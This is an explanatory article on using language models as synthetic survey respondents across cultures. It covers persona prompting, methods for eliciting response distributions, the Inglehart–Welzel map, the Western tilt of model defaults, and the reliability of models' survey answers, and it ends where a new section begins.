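# Whether language models can simulate the values of respondents from different cultures

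## How a language model is made to answer a survey as someone else

Values surveys ask people how important God is in their lives, whether they trust most other people, and whether abortion is ever justifiable. Since the early 2020s, researchers have put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and other assistants, and instructed them to answer as a person from a particular country, or of a particular age, sex or faith. They then compare the models' answers with those real people gave interviewers. A synthetic respondent is the set of survey answers a model gives as some person or population.

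A representative survey of dozens of countries is expensive and takes years, and some populations are hard to reach. If synthetic respondents matched real ones, researchers could test questions on them before running a survey, or ask about places and periods that no survey covers. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that models are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, but concede that results have been limited and that few social scientists have adopted the method. Whether models are good enough for more than that depends on how researchers get answers from them and on what counts as a match.

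### From a prompt to an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). A token is a word or part of a word. To generate text, a program samples one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls the sampling. At 0, the program always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen.

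A persona prompt is text placed before a question to tell the model whom to answer as. It works by changing the context from which the model predicts the next word. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect of context with a simple example. After "Can you come", a model might assign a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas", but after "Can you eat" the order reverses. Similarly, the text that follows "I am a strong Republican" in the training data differs on average from the text that follows "I am a strong Democrat", so a model that predicts both well has to assign different probabilities to the words that come after each.

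Post-training complicates this method for today's assistants. This further training turns a text predictor into an assistant and rewards replies that human raters like. A phrase such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" then doesn't determine what the output will resemble. It may pull the output toward what such men say, but Anthis and colleagues point out that it may equally pull it toward blog posts about ethnicity, or toward the stereotype that a user who mentions ethnicity seems to want.

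*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a complete example. Its prompt for Thailand describes the model as "an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". This is country prompting, because the persona names only a country. The prompt then gives a question from the World Values Survey: taking all things together, how happy would you say you are, from 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy)? The instructions are to reply with a number and no reasons. The prompt ends with "Your score number:", so the most likely next token is by far a digit, and that digit is the model's answer.

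Tao and colleagues set the temperature to 0, asked each question in ten slightly different wordings ("a typical person", "an individual", "a world citizen") and averaged the results. Their method therefore simulates a typical Thai's answer but doesn't measure how much Thais disagree. To measure disagreement, a researcher needs a response distribution, the share of the population that chooses each answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that she raises the temperature to 1, sends the Thai prompt 1,000 times, and gets 310 replies of "1", 560 of "2", 110 of "3" and 20 of "4". The simulated distribution is 31, 56, 11 and 2 per cent. If the real shares were 39, 50, 9 and 2 per cent, half the sum of the absolute differences would be 0.08. This number is the total variation distance, and it means that 8 per cent of the simulated respondents would have to change their answer for the two distributions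 to match.

She could also vary the persona, sending one prompt for a young farmer and another for a retired teacher, until the mix of personas matches the country's population. The answers then vary partly because the personas differ, not only because the model samples its answers at random.

### Three ways to obtain the distribution

Repeated sampling means sending the model the same prompt many times. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) calculates each option's share as the number of replies that name it divided by the number of valid replies. This relies on the large assumption that variation between one model's replies represents disagreement between people. A model may instead give the answer it rates as most typical nearly every time, even where a third of the population disagrees. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026)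 found something similar in a study of travel choices. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had to name one destination at a time for departures from a single airport, and its answers were concentrated on very few destinations at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1.0.

Instead of sampling answers repeatedly, a researcher can read the probabilities of the answer options directly. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) takes the log-probability that each answer letter comes next, exponentiates it, and divides by the sum over all the options. In the Thai example, the model might put 0.09 on "1", 0.72 on "2", 0.08 on "3" and 0.01 on "4", with the remaining 0.10 on tokens that aren't answers. Dividing by 0.90 gives 10, 80, 9 and 1 per cent. When every answer is a single token, repeated sampling at temperature 1 would converge on these shares. Reading the probabilities takes less computation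 and avoids sampling noise, but it rests on the same assumption as sampling. It can also be difficult in practice. Argyle and colleagues had to add up the probabilities of "Donald", "Trump", "TRUMP" and other spellings to get one candidate's total, and most companies that sell access to models reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

The remaining method is to ask the model what share of a population would pick each option. The model writes out the percentages, and this reply is called a verbalised distribution. For the question "How much do you trust vaccines?", *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives [0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05] as an example reply, and averages three such replies. The model is estimating a statistic about the population rather than imitating an individual member. This method assumes that the model has gained roughly correct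 knowledge of the population from training and can express it in numbers.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared these routes in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, but instead of sampling repeatedly, they had the model write a sequence of 30 answers in one reply. They first asked the model to flip a coin whose bias was stated in the prompt, so it had been told the right distribution. The probability the model assigned to "heads" was still far from the stated figure, while the written sequences and the verbalised odds came much closer. The same ordering held for real opinions, taken from American surveys, cross-national surveys including the WVS, and book ratings. The total variation distances, averaged over groups and questions, are below (lower is better).

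| Model | Verbalised | Sequence of 30 answers | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

When researchers read the option probabilities directly, all three models had a larger error than the 0.363 that results from assuming every option is equally popular. Much of GPT-4's error came from putting too much probability on one answer. A correction that evens out the probabilities reduced its error to 0.273 but barely helped Llama 3. Part of the gap between the verbalised and sequence columns is sampling error, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would have an error of 0.115 by chance.

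These models are old now, but the pattern persists in newer ones. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared verbalised distributions with ones built from repeated answers on nine behavioural-science tasks and found that the verbalised ones tend to be more accurate. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tried to reduce the problem by training small models to draw answers in the proportions listed in a prompt, including opinion distributions. This training improves how the models sample but gives them no new information about Thailand, because the prompt supplies the proportions.

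Verbalised distributions have been a popular choice for this reason; *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted them after reviewing the alternatives. However, if the model gives percentages for one question at a time, we may learn how many Thais are happy and how many trust strangers, but not whether the happy people are also the ones who trust strangers. The model may also give an accurate percentage because the published survey results were in its training text, a problem known as leakage.

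### The World Values Survey and its map

Most of the comparisons use the World Values Survey (WVS) as their human benchmark. It grew out of the European Values Study in 1981 under Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, and has since run in more than 120 societies. Its seventh wave (2017–2022) has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. Adding the European study brings the total to 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. The survey samples adults living in private households, whatever their citizenship. National teams translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15 per cent of the population speaks, and most interviews are face to face.

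Under the guidelines, a country of more than two million people should have an effective sample of 1,200. A share near one half therefore has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and researchers cannot show that a simulation is more accurate than that on a single item. The survey year also differed by country. Americans answered in the spring of 2017, Uruguayans in early 2022 and Indians in June 2023, after the nominal end of the wave. A prompt that says only "living in India" doesn't specify which year's answers researchers will use to score the model. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026.

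The Inglehart–Welzel map, which Inglehart devised with the political scientist Christian Welzel, uses ten indicators from the survey: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality, the justifiability of abortion, national pride, and two indices. The post-materialist index measures whether people value free speech and a say in government over order and stable prices. The autonomy index is based on the qualities they want children to learn, such as independence or obedience.

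One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes it as a measure of how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. Answers about God, authority and abortion affect the score on this axis. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end stress economic and physical security, while those at the self-expression end stress well-being, trust, tolerance and the freedom to plan their own lives.

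A population becomes a point as follows. Each person's ten answers are first put on a common scale: subtract the mean of all respondents and divide by the standard deviation. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sums of the ten scores that capture the most variation, and a rotation of the axes makes each easier to interpret. Tao and colleagues, who followed the survey association's own procedure, rescale the two resulting scores to

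x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01 (traditional to secular-rational)

and average them over a country's respondents in each survey, then over its surveys. To place a model on the map they apply the same means, standard deviations and weights to its ten answers. The error for a country is the straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's.

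The map distinguishes countries better than it distinguishes individuals. In Tao and colleagues' data, the two components account for 39 per cent of the variation among individuals. According to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), Inglehart found that two such dimensions account for over half of the variation between countries, and the same two emerged when 23 more countries were added. The sets of questions differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A country's point is also an average of averages, so a model that gave identical answers for every Thai respondent could match Thailand's point exactly.

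Researchers reword some survey items for language models. *World Value Survey Data* reproduces the survey's national pride question as "How proud are you to be FRENCH?", with an instruction to substitute the local nationality. Tao and colleagues asked the models how proud they were "to be your nationality", which is clear when the prompt names a country such as Thailand but means little when it names none. Answers without a named country make up a model's default profile, which leans Western.

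### Where the idea came from

Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to simulate respondents to American political surveys, chiefly the American National Election Studies (ANES) of 2012, 2016 and 2020. They did not set out to study cultures. For each human participant, they wrote a first-person backstory from that person's recorded traits ("Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male.") and had GPT-3 continue it. This produced a "silicon sample" with one simulated respondent for each human participant.

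Their starting point was a familiar complaint, that language models reproduce the biases of their training text. They argued that a model contains many biases, each belonging to some group of people, and that the right backstory can select among them. Algorithmic fidelity is their name for the degree to which relations between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in human groups. They asked for repeated evidence on four criteria:

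- Readers cannot tell the model's responses from human ones (the "social science Turing test").
- Readers can work back from a response to the background in the prompt (backward continuity).
- The response follows naturally from that background (forward continuity).
- Relations among ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in human data (pattern correspondence).

They set no numerical threshold for any of the four. Fidelity still matters because, according to *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers could generalise from the model to real people if it is high, but such inferences are invalid if it is low.

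In the first of three studies, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as 2,107 Americans had done. Human judges thought a person had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 60.1 per cent of the human lists and 52.8 per cent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

The second study had GPT-3 complete the sentence "In [year], I voted for…". The simulated Republican share was 39.1 per cent in 2012, compared with 40.4 among ANES respondents; 43.2 compared with 47.7 in 2016; and 47.2 compared with 41.2 in 2020, the only one of these elections held after GPT-3's training text ended. The error grew each time, and GPT-3 went from underestimating the Republican share to overestimating it in 2020. Its answers matched individual respondents' votes 85 to 89 per cent of the time over the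 whole sample, but the backstories included party identification, which comes close to stating the vote. Agreement was 97 per cent among strong partisans, but among pure independents, whose backstories reveal little about their vote, it was 53 per cent in 2020, about the level expected by chance.

In the third study, GPT-3 received eleven of a person's survey answers and predicted the twelfth. Pairs of items were associated about as strongly in its predictions as in the human data, with an average difference of −0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is better evidence for pattern correspondence than the voting study because GPT-3 reproduced weak relations between items as well as strong ones. However, the test still relied on real people for eleven of every twelve answers.

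All of this evidence comes from one country, and Argyle and colleagues confined their claim to American politics and public opinion. Their own algebra shows why it might not travel. Write B for a person's background and V for the vote. The simulated result is then a weighted sum,

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B),

taken over all backgrounds. Silicon sampling corrects P(B), the mix of people, by copying it from a representative survey, since the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of anyone. It leaves P(V | B) alone. If the model has learned the wrong answers for a rural Ethiopian woman, then adding the right number of rural Ethiopian women to the sample does not help. American partisans have left an enormous amount of text about how they think, and most of the peoples in the WVS have left far less, or have left it in other languages.

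### What "simulate" can mean

Researchers who say that a model simulates a country's values may mean any of six things, and a model can succeed at one and fail at another.

1. It matches the average. The model's typical answer lies near the country's mean, or its point on the map near the country's point.
2. It matches the distribution, so that the right share of people gives each answer. If half a country rates abortion 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it 10, a model that wavers between 5 and 6 has the average right and describes nobody.
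3. It matches the differences between countries. A model could place every country too far toward the secular end by the same amount and still get these right; it could also come fairly close to each country while shrinking the gaps between them.
4. It matches the value structure, meaning the pattern of correlations among a population's values, such as the circle in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Shuffling each column of a survey separately leaves every distribution intact and destroys every correlation.
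5. It matches change over time. Agreement with a society at one date (snapshot alignment) does not imply agreement with how far, or in which direction, it moved between two dates (change alignment).
6. It can serve as evidence for a theory of how people or societies come by their values. Success on everything above would not be enough for this if the model had learned the survey results, or the theory itself, from its training text. Nor would it be enough if the model reached human-looking answers by a process unlike the human one, a problem that Anthis and colleagues call "alienness".

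## The values models express when given no identity

A model's default profile is the set of answers it gives when the prompt names no country or identity. It isn't a failed simulation, because the prompt didn't ask for one, and it is a poor guide to how well the model imitates others. Tao and colleagues placed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Its default answers were 4.10 units from Jordan, farther than from any other country they studied, and only 0.20 from Finland. When the prompt named the country, the distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, while the distance from Finland rose to 2.43. GPT-4o therefore imitated Jordanians much better than Finns.

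A model's default values still matter when it is given an identity, because the prompt may not move it far enough away from them. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, telling models to answer as a member of one of 22 American groups brought most models' answers closer to that group's. The improvement was usually about the same for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others.

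### Where the defaults lie

In a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Tao and colleagues compared the values expressed by five OpenAI models with those of 107 countries and territories. For the default profile, they told the model only that it was "an average human being". Taken literally, that describes someone in the middle of the world's population, but all five models leaned toward self-expression values. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands, GPT-3.5 Turbo to Sweden, and GPT-4 to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand. The models differed more on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average and GPT-3.5 Turbo was well to the secular side.

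The researchers then named each country in turn. The distances below are averages over countries.

| Model | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named | Share of countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

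For the three later models, country prompting improved the match for 71 to 81 per cent of countries. That share is a crude measure because it ignores the size of the improvement. GPT-3 improved on more countries than GPT-4o, but its average distance fell by only 0.28, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o. After prompting, GPT-4o's average distance was 1.57, about the same as the distance between its default and Uruguay. GPT-4o's match worsened most for countries that its default mainly already matched, such as Luxembourg and Switzerland. Taiwan was an exception, as its distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

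The map uses only ten questions and reduces the answers to two numbers. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) used 262 variables from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, which covered 94,278 respondents in 65 nations, and drew 1,000 answers to each question from an OpenAI GPT model. They objected that AI researchers compare models with "humans" as if people everywhere were alike, although psychologists have found large differences between populations. People in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are unusual in many of these respects.

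Atari and colleagues gave each nation a similarity score by correlating its average human answers with GPT's answers across all the variables. For the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, the correlation between that distance and the similarity score was −0.70. GPT's answers tended to resemble people's answers less in societies culturally farther from the United States, and distance accounted for about half of the variation in similarity between countries. A rank correlation gave nearly the same figure, −0.72.

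GPT's similarity to a country also had a correlation of 0.85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, 0.85 with the logarithm of GDP per head, and 0.69 with the share of people online. Wealth and cultural closeness to the United States tend to go together, so these correlations don't show which of them matters, and it doesn't follow that GPT resembled Americans in particular. In a cluster analysis, GPT fell closest to the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports that Durmus and colleagues (2023) also found some South American countries among the better matches on other cross-national questions.

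Atari and colleagues tested thinking style as well as attitudes. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. WEIRD participants pair by category more often. Across 1,100 runs of 20 such triads, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The researchers also asked GPT for ten ways an average person might complete "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits, as WEIRD people do, and fewer family ties and social roles.

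### Which Westerners

A country's average doesn't show how much its people disagree. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* compared nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans, using 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. The similarity score is 1 when a model's distribution of answers is identical to a group's, and it falls the farther answers must move along the response scale to make the two match. Confusing "a great deal" with "not at all" therefore lowers the score more than confusing it with "a fair amount".

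Base models, which are trained to predict text and have had no post-training, came closest to Americans who were moderate, had low incomes, and were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. For example, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 with those earning $100,000 or more. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, scored 0.692 with the lower-income group and 0.708 with the higher-income group.

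These gaps between income groups are small compared with the fall from around 0.8 to around 0.7 for both groups. The fall happened because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer. That answer tended to be the most common one among liberals and moderates, so the model matched their majority view but almost none of their disagreement. For example, more than 99 per cent of its answers approved of Joe Biden. On religion, however, its answers were closest to those of conservatives. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly. "American values" therefore describes a model's default answers only loosely, even when the United States is the nearest country.

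### Newer models, and how near the nearest country is

The models in these three studies are now old, but newer models show the same tilt. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's values survey, which scores countries on dimensions such as individualism. With no culture specified, most of them were closest to the United States.

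Every model has a nearest country, however, even if the model is far from all countries. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, placed 106 models and about 95,000 WVS respondents in a space defined by the ten basic values of Schwartz's theory, among them power, tradition and benevolence. They compared whole distributions, not only averages. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were farther than that from even their closest country. About 92 per cent of the gap came from differences in average values, and little from differences in spread.

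Most of the large commercial models came closest to the rarest of five types of respondent, which makes up about a tenth of the sample and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 625 invented scenarios, while the human respondents gave ordinary survey interviews, so the scenarios may explain some of the gap. But Atari and colleagues had already found that GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth principal components of the WVS answers. A two-axis map leaves these out, so a model that appears next to Finland on the map can still be unlike any country when more dimensions are included.

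### Models built in China

Nearly all the early evidence concerned American models. If models reflect the values of the country where they were built, Chinese models should give answers closer to those of Chinese people, particularly since Beijing requires domestic developers to embed socialist values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten models from each country. It used 19 WVS items on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable, and the 36-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people value care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered every item 20 times in each condition, in English and in Chinese.

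The researchers standardised each model's and each person's ratings, so that a habit of giving high marks wouldn't count as a value, and compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the items have the same relative standing in both lists. On the World Values Survey items, with no persona, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference to the gap.

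The WVS result is the more convincing of the two. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so almost any profile would look a little American on it. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that the skew toward American answers was substantially larger in each of the 20 models than in the Chinese average. The WVS comparison has a different weakness, which is that five models, including Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, refused some items in all 20 runs, so the analysis excludes them.

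Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *AI models as cultural beings*, also published in *PNAS Nexus*. They gave scales from cultural psychology to two versions of ChatGPT and two of Baidu's ErnieBot, and found that each largely reflected the norms, values and cognitive tendencies of the culture its training data came from. The two studies tested different models and measured different things, and they may also differ in the effect of language.

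The choice of models explains little of the difference between the two studies. Tan and colleagues tested models from one Chinese developer, Baidu, while Haslett and colleagues tested models from several, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 leaned American on the moral questionnaire, like the other 19 models. The older ErnieBot versions may have been more distinctively Chinese, although the developer's country is an unreliable guide to the values of newer models too. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), DeepSeek's models and GPT-5 stayed close to American answers on Hofstede's survey even with Chinese prompts or a Chinese persona. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could come acceptably close to either country's answers, so these two American models were better than DeepSeek's at giving Chinese answers.

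Prompt language may matter more on the kind of scale Tan and colleagues used. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026), an article from MIT Sloan, describes an experiment that gave ChatGPT and ERNIE measures of social orientation and cognitive style in both Chinese and English. The answers were more relationship-focused and context-aware in Chinese, and more individualistic and analytical in English. A comparison of ChatGPT in English with ErnieBot in Chinese would therefore find cultural differences even if the two models were identical. Prompt language can't explain the Chinese models' poor match with Chinese respondents on the WVS items, because Haslett and colleagues had already compared those respondents with the models' Chinese-language answers. When they also varied the persona, matching the survey language to the respondent's raised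 similarity by only 0.042.

The studies seem to disagree mainly because they measure different things. The WVS items that contributed most to the models' resemblance to Americans concern homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming benefits one isn't entitled to. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of the other two. A model could give liberal answers to all four items and still reason about people in terms of relationships and context, which is closer to what Tan and colleagues tested.

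Other measures give similar results. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), two Chinese models responded in Chinese to statements taken from debates. Taken together, their answers closely reflected Chinese sociocultural values, although DeepSeek's differed from Hofstede's scores for China. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) reports a study that found models tend to adopt the ideological perspective of the companies and countries behind them. Political ideology is distinct from sexual ethics, however. Chinese models also generally beat American ones on questions about Chinese history and literature in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026), but those questions tested knowledge rather than default values.

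The two findings may be compatible, because a Chinese model's values can be closer to Chinese people's values than an American model's are, while both models are still closer to Americans. Haslett and colleagues found a small difference of this kind on the WVS items.

### What causes the tilt

The most common explanation is the training text. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half the text on the web is in English. Atari and colleagues, who summarize the problem as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", note that some 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023. There is some evidence that models pick up different outlooks from text in different languages. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American models, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. That difference is more likely to come from Chinese-language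 training text than from anything the developers intended.

Training text could also explain why Chinese models give American answers. Their developers need as much text as they can get, and much of what is available is in English. They may also have trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged DeepSeek did. Haslett and colleagues point out that copying would explain the resemblance but not why American models gave those answers in the first place.

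The American polls suggest that training text is not the only cause of the tilt. The base models resembled moderate, poorer Christians, and the liberal graduate profile appeared only in OpenAI's post-trained models. That profile resembled the people OpenAI had reported hiring to rate answers for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about training text from work by David Rozado, who found that chat models lean left on political tests while their base versions are comparatively neutral.

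A base model's neutral score on a political test may only mean that it had no consistent answers, since random answers would also score as neutral. In the Pew comparison, AI21's post-trained model kept much the same profile as the base models, so human feedback doesn't always make a model answer like a liberal graduate. Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback explains why GPT-3.5 Turbo was so much more secular than GPT-3. But their "GPT-3" was text-davinci-002, which *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* classifies as post-trained, so they were comparing two kinds of post-training.

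Open models allow a better test, because researchers can compare a base model with the assistant built from it. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training made the values of such models more concentrated and moved their average. The average moved almost straight toward the human reference point in Alibaba's Qwen, but in a quite different direction in Meta's early Llama models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) looked at cases where a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. Post-training shifted Llama strongly, and Qwen mildly, toward allowing the preference, but shifted DeepSeek and the model from the French company Mistral toward following the norm. The direction of the shift did not follow the developer's nationality. Post-training changes a model's default profile, but whether it makes the profile more Western depends on what the developer rewards.

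Ziaei followed Llama 3.1 70B through the stages of post-training that turned it into the assistant Tulu 3. The prompts contained detailed personas, so the results are evidence about simulation rather than about the values the model expresses by default. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means that the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones.

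| Stage | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example instructions and replies | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The gap between Western and other countries opened at the first stage of post-training, and the later stages didn't close it. This is the most direct evidence that post-training affects countries unequally, but it doesn't prove that the pretraining text covered them equally. In every country, the base model's answers varied more than people's did, and erratic answers would look equally varied for every country even if the model had learned far more about Australians than about Nigerians.

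The surveys may make the models look more Western than they are. An assistant trained to be pleasant and tolerant will tend to report happiness, trust in strangers and acceptance of homosexuality. Those answers put it near the Nordic countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, whether or not it has absorbed Nordic values. Developers also train models to be harmless, and the care items on the moral questionnaire mostly measure avoiding harm. American respondents rated those items highest of all, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. When Haslett and colleagues removed the care items, the gap between the models' similarity to Americans and to Chinese people shrank by about a third.

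But the choice of survey can't account for the whole tilt. Atari and colleagues found similar patterns when they analysed six sets of WVS questions separately, including those on happiness, trust and economic values. The results of their triad task are even harder to dismiss, because pairing hair with beard is no more polite or harmless than pairing hair with shampoo. A preference for pairing by category is more likely to come from the training text than from training a model to be agreeable.

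## Whether a model's survey answers measure a stable position

Placing a model near Finland on the Inglehart–Welzel map assumes that the model would land in about the same place if the researchers repeated the survey or slightly reworded the prompt. Psychologists call this consistency reliability. An instrument must also be valid, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. If the prompt names no country, a model could still give the same answer every time to the question about national pride. That answer would be reliable, but it's unclear what it would measure.

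Psychologists validated these questionnaires on people, and that validation doesn't automatically carry over to models. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, point out that the questionnaires assume a respondent's values stay much the same across situations, which is broadly true of people. Comparisons between populations also require measurement invariance, meaning that the questions relate to the underlying value the same way in each population. Without it, as *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) notes, researchers can't directly compare scores even between two human samples surveyed in different languages. They also need to check for invariance before comparing a model with a country.

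### Measuring the noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure with twelve models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine open models with at most eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each model and each of the ten questions behind the map, they calculated three standard deviations:

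- **σ_seed** is the sampling noise. They sent the same prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.
- **σ_prompt** is the noise from wording. They kept the question fixed and put 30 different instructions before it, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent ("a typical person", "a world citizen") with three tones: neutral, friendly and combative.
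- **σ_culture** is the spread between models. They averaged each model's answers to the question and took the standard deviation of those averages.

The noise-to-signal ratio for model m and question q is then

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The Chinese model Yi-6B rated the importance of God from 1 to 10. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.48 across seeds and 0.99 across prompts, while the models' averages had a standard deviation of 1.90. The ratio of noise to variation between models is (1.48 + 0.99) / 1.90 = 1.30, so the noise in a single answer is larger than the typical difference between models.

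The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42 per cent) of the 117 model-question pairs that had one, and the median was 0.87. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini's on only two, although both are OpenAI models and went through the same procedure. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that their software may have misread GPT-4o's answers because of how they were phrased, but they have no direct evidence for this. Anthropic doesn't let users set a seed, so the study recorded Claude's sampling noise as zero, which makes Claude's ratios underestimates. Even so, when Claude rated how justifiable homosexuality is, 25 of the 29 other prompts produced a different answer from the first.

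Changing only the tone of the prompt shifted Mistral-7B's position on the map by as much as 2.41 units, more than half the distance Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o's default profile and Jordan. Qwen2.5-3B's position never shifted by more than 0.11 units.

Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Developers are most likely to train models to avoid contested topics, so the missing answers aren't random, and those topics account for much of the separation between countries on the map. Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can also make the answers less reliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" to get around a refusal by AceGPT-7B, the median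 ratio for that question was 1.45, and it fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's own wording.

Despite this noise, the Western tilt replicated. All ten models with a position fell in the self-expression half of the map, and their average position was 0.39 units from the reference position that Nguyen and Ahmad took from Tao and colleagues. Their scores varied much more on the traditional-secular axis, from −1.72 on the traditional side to 3.96, far into the secular side.

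### What a high ratio rules out

The tilt toward self-expression is compatible with so many high ratios because each ratio divides the noise by the spread between models. Suppose twelve models all rate the justifiability of homosexuality close to 9 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between them and 0.3 of noise in each. The ratio is 2, so the noise is too large to distinguish the models, but all twelve are clearly far from a country whose average rating is 2. A high ratio therefore undermines the claim that one model is closer to Sweden and another to Japan, but not the claim that both lean toward self-expression. Testing the second claim requires comparing the noise with the differences between countries.

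Nguyen and Ahmad also chose an upper bound for the numerator by adding the two kinds of noise, so 49 is a high count. If the two kinds are independent, the usual way to combine them is the square root of the sum of their squares, which would lower Yi-6B's ratio from 1.30 to 0.94. The ratio also describes a single answer, whereas a position on the map is less noisy because it averages answers to several prompts.

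Nguyen and Ahmad state that a low ratio shows only reliability, and that a model could pass on every question even if its answers had nothing to do with what the questions measure in people.

### Answers that depend on the order of the options

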